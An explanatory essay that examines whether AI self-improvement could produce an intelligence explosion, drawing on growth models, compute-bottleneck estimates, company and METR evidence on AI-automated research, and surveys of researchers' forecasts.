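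AI systems improve in steps, because each system has to be finished before it can help build the next. The equation dA/dt = kA^r instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went straight back into research. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If instead a new system appears only once a year and adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

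A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds occur before that date. Ord proved that growth in steps is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

The generation time can approach zero without producing a singularity. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit. A hundred rounds take about five years and ten thousand take nearly ten, so there is no singularity, however large the gain in each round. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about a hundred years, and even small and shrinking gains can lead to infinity. A process can therefore be singular and still be slow for most of its course.

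In the continuous equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential is singular. When improvement happens in steps, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but never singular. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), using a different model, also finds that when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can feed on itself. It adds that companies that share their improvements can together set off self-amplifying progress even if none could do so alone.

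Chalmers's version of Good's argument doesn't specify generation time, the length of each round of improvement. The 49 rounds of 10% gains that add up to a hundredfold rise take less than a year if each round lasts a week, and more than twelve years if each lasts three months. The proportionality thesis is the same in both cases, but only the faster rise resembles an explosion.

### Phases and ceilings

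Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A program can rewrite the instructions and tools around a language model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains soon run out. Better training methods take months to put into practice, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

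He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. First, AI progress is exponential at a pace set by human researchers. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. When generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capabilities approach a ceiling and growth levels off, as at the top of an S-curve. This assumes that each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor until near the ceiling. If the gains shrink earlier, the fast exponential phase could be short or absent.

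An intelligence explosion might stop only at the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. But growth could stop much earlier. Neural networks may fall well short of the best possible design, and silicon chips well short of the best possible hardware. Some knowledge may be missing from any data that a machine could get during the explosion. Energy could also run out, since the solar system has only one star and spreading to others is slow. Two explosions could end at different levels, because later systems may inherit weaknesses from the AI system that started the explosion.

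There is some evidence for such early limits. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review systems that revise their own answers, prompts or code, and report that most stop improving after a few rounds. They suggest that a system must be able to simulate and examine its own workings before it can keep improving itself without outside help, a threshold they liken to von Neumann's critical size. They think current models do this only in part. This explanation of why the loops stall is a hypothesis, and it does not rule out progress through loops that rely on outside tests, as most AI research does.

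### How the choice of measure changes the result

Whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the choice of scale, as with the logarithmic Elo ratings for chess. Singular growth depends less on the scale. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same answer on both scales. But the answer can change if only one of the scales has a maximum. For example, as a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them could rise to infinity, while its percentage correct would only reach 100%.

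This affects a popular measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at that kind of task, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

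Efficiency, as a measure, has the same weakness. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Unlimited computing power might not help nearly as much where nobody can say exactly what a good answer is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes "narrow" abilities, useful for improving algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones doing so. Machines would then surpass human intelligence at some tasks, but Good's definition requires them to surpass it at all tasks.

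### Whether computing power blocks the loop

In the simple model, progress depends on research labour alone. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, more researchers are useless without more computing power, and vice versa. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, adding researchers cannot raise the speed of research above a certain maximum. The table gives that maximum, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

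| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

The research group Epoch AI argued that computing power would soon stop an explosion driven by software alone. It admitted that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that in American manufacturing the figure for labour and capital is about 0.7. Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objected that the factory data cover changes of about a factor of two in the balance between workers and machines, whereas an explosion would change it by many thousands. The data also compare more workers with fewer, not brilliant workers with ordinary ones. He found it implausible that unlimited numbers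 of superintelligent researchers could make progress only six times faster, and thought a σ between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. Computing power would then hardly matter early in an explosion but could stop it later. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%. (The gain is in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

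Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power and researchers can replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

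But the largest AI models grew enormously over the same period, so experiments close to their size required much more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

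Neither figure deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

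The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Davidson's best argument is that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen for ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, past progress depended partly on ever larger training runs, and better algorithms would bring smaller and smaller gains once the supply of chips stopped growing.

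The Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, includes a calculation for an intermediate case, in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and σ is exactly 1. There is then no maximum speed, but the return to research falls to about a third of its previous value, below the threshold for acceleration. The favourable estimates that Chan and colleagues used therefore depend on leaving out computing power.

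Cunningham and colleagues asked how much improvements in AI models would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that progress would accelerate only if those points roughly doubled research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% a point. They put the recent gain at about 9% a point, using engineers' own reports, which probably overstate the benefit. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by a little less than half. The gain per point seems to be rising, however, so the threshold may not be far off. They also warn of "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the research process until another part limits progress.

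If computing power turns out to be the obstacle, machines could help produce more of it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, since they need new factories. Davidson and colleagues combined several loops, including the one in which economic growth pays for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The infinity it reaches is no more credible than Solomonoff's, but the simulation suggests that a shortage of chips might delay an explosion without preventing it.

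### An explosion without a singularity

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. That is almost certainly impossible, because some part of every round of improvement takes time. Good's weaker claim requires only unprecedented speed and machines that leave human intelligence far behind. Exponential growth at machine speed would meet that description even if it later levelled off. A one-time increase in the pace of research might also meet it. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and altered nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

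This more modest explosion is possible but not assured. It would happen only if automated research, using the available chips, outpaced the growing difficulty of finding new ideas for long enough, and estimates differ on whether it would.

Observers could also misread an explosion while it was happening. Suppose a measure of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model, this pattern points to a singularity. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would grow about 300-fold in a year and never become infinite. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity, and suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

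## Observations and experiments on AI systems doing AI research

The growth models assume that machines can take over AI research, as Good's definition does. People can now check this assumption by observation, because AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones.

The evidence bears on three stages that are easy to confuse: assistance, where people do most of the work and AI helps them; automation, where AI does most of the work; and compounding, where each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Good's intelligence explosion requires compounding, which neither assistance nor automation guarantees.

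### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude as a coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

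Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have still more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this reasoning, and the condition is hard to meet, since an agent can easily write ten lines where a person would have written five.

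Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

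At OpenAI, agents ran for 3.1 working days in mid-August for every day a human researcher worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

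The most direct figure on automation comes from Anthropic, where Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. About three-quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement, so automation is well documented for writing code but not for AI research as a whole.

Anthropic's experience also supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Once agents produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

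Both companies chose which figures to publish and benefit from appearing to be ahead, so their admissions about human intervention and exaggerated measures are more persuasive.

### Tests on fixed tasks

Researchers can compare models more fairly by giving each one the same task. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models properly.

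Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and tells the model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The test also sets the goal in advance, and choosing the goal is the hardest decision in research.

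PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do post-training, the later stage of development that makes a raw language model useful. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with other tests, as evidence that the best systems have gone from completing AI research tasks that take experts seconds, in 2023, to ones that take hours to days. An agent that succeeded at post-training would show that it can refine an existing model, but not that it can design one better than itself.

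In another Anthropic experiment, agents chose their own methods for studying how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours two people would work in an ordinary week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

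Anthropic then tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and had it propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the test is not evidence that they have better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

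*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a simpler trial. Conitzer, a computer scientist, used a single prompt to tell a publicly available AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system trained one from scratch without further help, then made some improvements on request. The new model was much weaker than the system that trained it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The trial shows that an AI system can carry out all the steps of training a language model, but not that it can build one more capable than itself.

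### Experiments on people at work

An AI that does well on tests may not make people more productive. METR measures AI's effect on productivity by having software developers choose tasks from their own work and randomly deciding whether they may use AI on each one. In its first such experiment, in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

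Better AI has since made the experiment harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore leaves out the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its newer estimate of how much AI helps is probably too low.

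Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and they put the increase in speed at three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 result.

Even a correct productivity figure would not show how much faster AI improves. Researchers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity would have to rise by roughly ten times as much as it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a factor of about 40 and guesses that about five would be enough. A true fourfold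 gain would nearly double Anthropic's pace if the required factor is five, but would make only a modest difference if it is 40.

### Whether progress has sped up

Another approach is to measure the pace of progress and then ask how much of any change is due to AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

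METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

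METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year's worth of progress each year, and AI would account for 0.8 of that extra year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

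Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. In August, it had written in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version was less certain, and that METR used it to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

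Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents wrote very little of Anthropic's code. This speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace without any feedback loop. The case for a loop at Anthropic depends on METR's 80% figure, the least certain number in METR's assessment.

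### Mathematics and work that is hard to grade

Mathematics is one of AI's strongest subjects. Conitzer notes that AI succeeds at mathematical challenges and has come up with new research ideas, including one in mechanism design, a topic in economic theory. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof, and the same is true of much programming. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress on four measures and found it on three, which it says are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed none. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. There was also little data from before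 the rise of reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

An AI researcher can time a program in minutes but may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude itself did the grading.

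Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a system is not ultraintelligent if people are better than it at even one. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Conitzer finds that research papers written by AI are often hard for people to understand. No system described in this evidence meets Good's definition, however good it may be at mathematics.

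Yet an explosion might not require that much. Chalmers's version of the argument needs only one ability that feeds back into itself, and a machine that writes unreadable papers might still design excellent machines. Poor judgement about what to research is a more serious weakness. Anthropic replies that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and people continue to do it at their old speed, automating the rest could still make the whole up to twenty times faster, assuming people can choose well among many more results.

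### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that after sixty years there were "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. By El Louadi's account, systems built to improve themselves gained for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers conceived every major breakthrough in AI design between 2023 and 2025. El Louadi also argues that progress followed computing power smoothly and became more expensive. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

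The MMLU figures are poor evidence of diminishing returns, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion discredit Good's guesses about dates, but they do not contradict his prediction of what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, because none has existed. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do any useful part of an AI researcher's job.

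Evidence from 2026 weakens El Louadi's argument that people still supply all the ideas and that extra computing power explains all the gains. Agents designed every experiment in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, and METR found an acceleration that training compute could not explain. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that a model has originated a design as important as those El Louadi lists.

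El Louadi's central claim still holds, because no system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Favaro and Clark write, "We are not there yet," about AI that designs and develops its own successor. Conitzer points out that AI already speeds up the overall process of creating the next model, but some steps still need people.

### How to tell whether the gains compound

Of the three stages, assistance is thoroughly documented, automation is documented for code and a growing minority of research, and compounding is not documented. METR's assessment comes closest to documenting compounding. It suggests that AI has sped up the development of better AI at one company, but it does not show that the resulting models speed up the work more than their predecessors did.

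Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, explain why better models do not show that the "improver" has progressed. The improver is their term for the mechanism that proposes changes to a system, tests them, and selects and applies the best. A fixed improver can produce a better agent every time without getting better at improving agents. Researchers would therefore have to measure the improver separately. They could give successive generations of it the same starting model, computing power and time, and compare the models that each produces. Anthropic's speed test already has this form, but only for one narrow task.

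Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report standard measures. These include the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, how fast algorithms become more efficient, and how companies divide their spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for automated researchers. The spending figures would replace some of the guesses in estimates of whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

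Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have called for experiments on that dispute. Researchers could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. OpenAI had something like an accidental trial in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power used in reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI did not measure how much its researchers' discoveries suffered, the result that would matter most for an intelligence explosion.

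METR could also repeat its assessment with each new generation of models. If AI's contribution to the pace of research rose every time, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be good evidence of compounding. If the pace doubled once and then stayed the same, AI would have given research a one-time boost.

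## Surveys of researchers and the record of past forecasts

Researchers can only experiment on AI systems that already exist. For future systems, people rely on forecasts, and the accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust new ones.

### Good's predictions sixty years on

In 1965 Good gave a date for the ultraintelligent machine and made a series of guesses about its design and funding.

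| Good's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Wrong. Nobody has built one yet. |
| Funders were unlikely to provide more than about £100 million | Much too low. El Louadi put AI research spending at $250 billion for 2025 alone. |
| Large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by 1980 | About twenty years too early |
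| The machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network | Right for today's leading systems |
| It would need millions of units working in parallel | Right for today's leading systems |
| It would handle ordinary language fluently, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry | Right, though critics may dispute "fine" |
| It would have an ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system under its control | Right. AI agents run programs and search the web. |
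| It would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement | Right, but not by the method he proposed |
| It would be easier to teach if it were partly a robot | Wrong so far. Language models learn mainly from text. |
| Tiny short-range radios might connect its artificial neurons | Wrong |

Good's most impressive guess was that a neural network could learn what words mean from experience, much as a child does, without a detailed theory of meaning from its makers. Language models do learn without such a theory. One approach at the time was to translate sentences into a formal language, which would have required engineers to solve every problem of semantics first.

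He was less successful with the details. Good proposed that an artificial synapse should have a small chance of becoming one step stronger whenever it contributed to a success. Developers now calculate how each connection affects the network's errors and adjust all the connections together. Language models also learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text, and reinforcement comes later. Good suggested the radios to avoid having to wire each neuron to thousands of others. Engineers instead store the strength of each connection as a number in memory, so most connections need no wire of their own.

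Good's successful predictions are a little less remarkable because he modeled his machine on the brain, which already has neurons, works in parallel and uses language. He was also describing the first ultraintelligent machine, whose design may differ from that of any present system. His success in predicting neural networks does not show that he was right about an intelligence explosion.

Good called his date "more probable than not", which leaves a substantial chance of being wrong, so one miss does not prove that his judgement was poor. But he offered no calculation to support the estimate, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978.

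### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, so his deadline has not yet passed. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years, and Vinge did not want his own forecast to keep moving back in the same way. His abstract, however, said "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023.

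Vinge based his window largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. If 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, the fastest supercomputers reached that power in 2008. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He has been right that the hardware would come first, but superhuman intelligence would have to arrive within about four years to meet his schedule.

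### What 25 researchers said about an explosion

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about Good's idea. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked, or had worked, at a leading AI company. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

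The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. A person could therefore expect such an explosion without expecting an ultraintelligent machine.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same route, in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally do whole projects alone. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for machines.

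Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep the AI systems that are best at research for internal use. If so, outsiders might not notice the start of an intelligence explosion.

The main split was between company researchers, most of whom saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvement, and academics, who more often thought that a conceptual breakthrough was missing. Company researchers have some grounds for optimism because they have watched models get past one supposed obstacle after another, but their employers also depend on investors' enthusiasm. Academics have reason for caution because their field has a long history of broken promises, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

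Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views. If seven people at AI companies have heard the same arguments at work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who reached the same view separately.

The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many researchers hold each view. People who find the idea silly are less likely to agree to discuss it for an hour, although the interviewers looked for people who disagreed. The interviewers also brought up AI 2027, a detailed scenario of runaway progress, before asking participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. The interviews took place before METR found faster progress at Anthropic, a finding that might have changed some minds.

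### Large surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers on a much larger scale in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. More than a thousand people who had published at top conferences answered the latest round, in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports one forecast from that round that has already proved badly wrong. The median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

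AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was a larger round, with responses from 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses (15%). It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047, assuming that nothing disrupts science.

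The survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 50% date for this was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another 69 years. The respondents seem to have had no settled view that would produce consistent answers to both questions. Quoting only the 2047 date can therefore make them seem to expect full automation much sooner than quoting only the 2116 date would.

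Even a single date depends on analysts' choices. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked the same questions, which makes the change between them a little easier to interpret. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Earlier polls asked different questions of much smaller groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions a 2011 poll in which 35 conference participants gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Experts therefore expected it in 39 years in 2011 and in 38 years in 2022, which is the kind of receding date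 that Platt complained about. By 2023 the wait had fallen to 24 years.

Critics of the 2023 survey objected that researchers who do not worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts found that most groups had replied at similar rates, which is some evidence against the objection, but the opinions of people who did not answer remain unknown. A smaller study illustrates how much selection could matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the dangers of AI answered a slightly reworded question from the 2023 survey. The question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. The researchers' median answer had been 5%, but the median in the Harvard audience, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%. Some of the difference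 may come from the two years between the surveys and from the new wording, but the audience was also not a representative sample.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a more recent survey in which over half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, and someone who thinks an intelligence explosion improbable could still hold it if the damage would be great enough.

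*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control them. It asks the American government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The same caution applies here, because the number of signatures does not show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

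### What laboratory leaders expect

Leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner than surveyed researchers do. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported, in *'It's Soon'*, that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Since "minimal" AGI is presumably easier to reach than a machine that could match Einstein, the two may disagree less than their dates suggest.

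Both forecasts are for AGI, which would be less capable than Good's machine. Even if both come true, getting from AGI to Good's machine could take longer than he believed. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would go beyond AGI, may arrive as soon as 2027.

Laboratory leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Their record is mixed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen, at least by Good's standard, which covers every intellectual activity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or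 2027, a forecast that has another year to run.

Todd compared various groups' forecasts with the progress of the past eighteen months and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped in the same proportion, AGI could arrive as late as 2035. But this pattern comes from short forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

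### Errors in both directions

Most other groups that Todd examined had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did worse than AI experts. Todd also underestimated it. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of specialists and superforecasters. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems in a programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The panel's 339 experts were more hopeful about mathematics than the researchers surveyed in 2024. *The Longitudinal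 Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports their estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The solution in 2026 is compatible with that estimate, but the estimate gives little reason to think they expected one within a year.

Todd had given a Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If many forecasters shared that assumption, averaging their answers could not correct it, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions.

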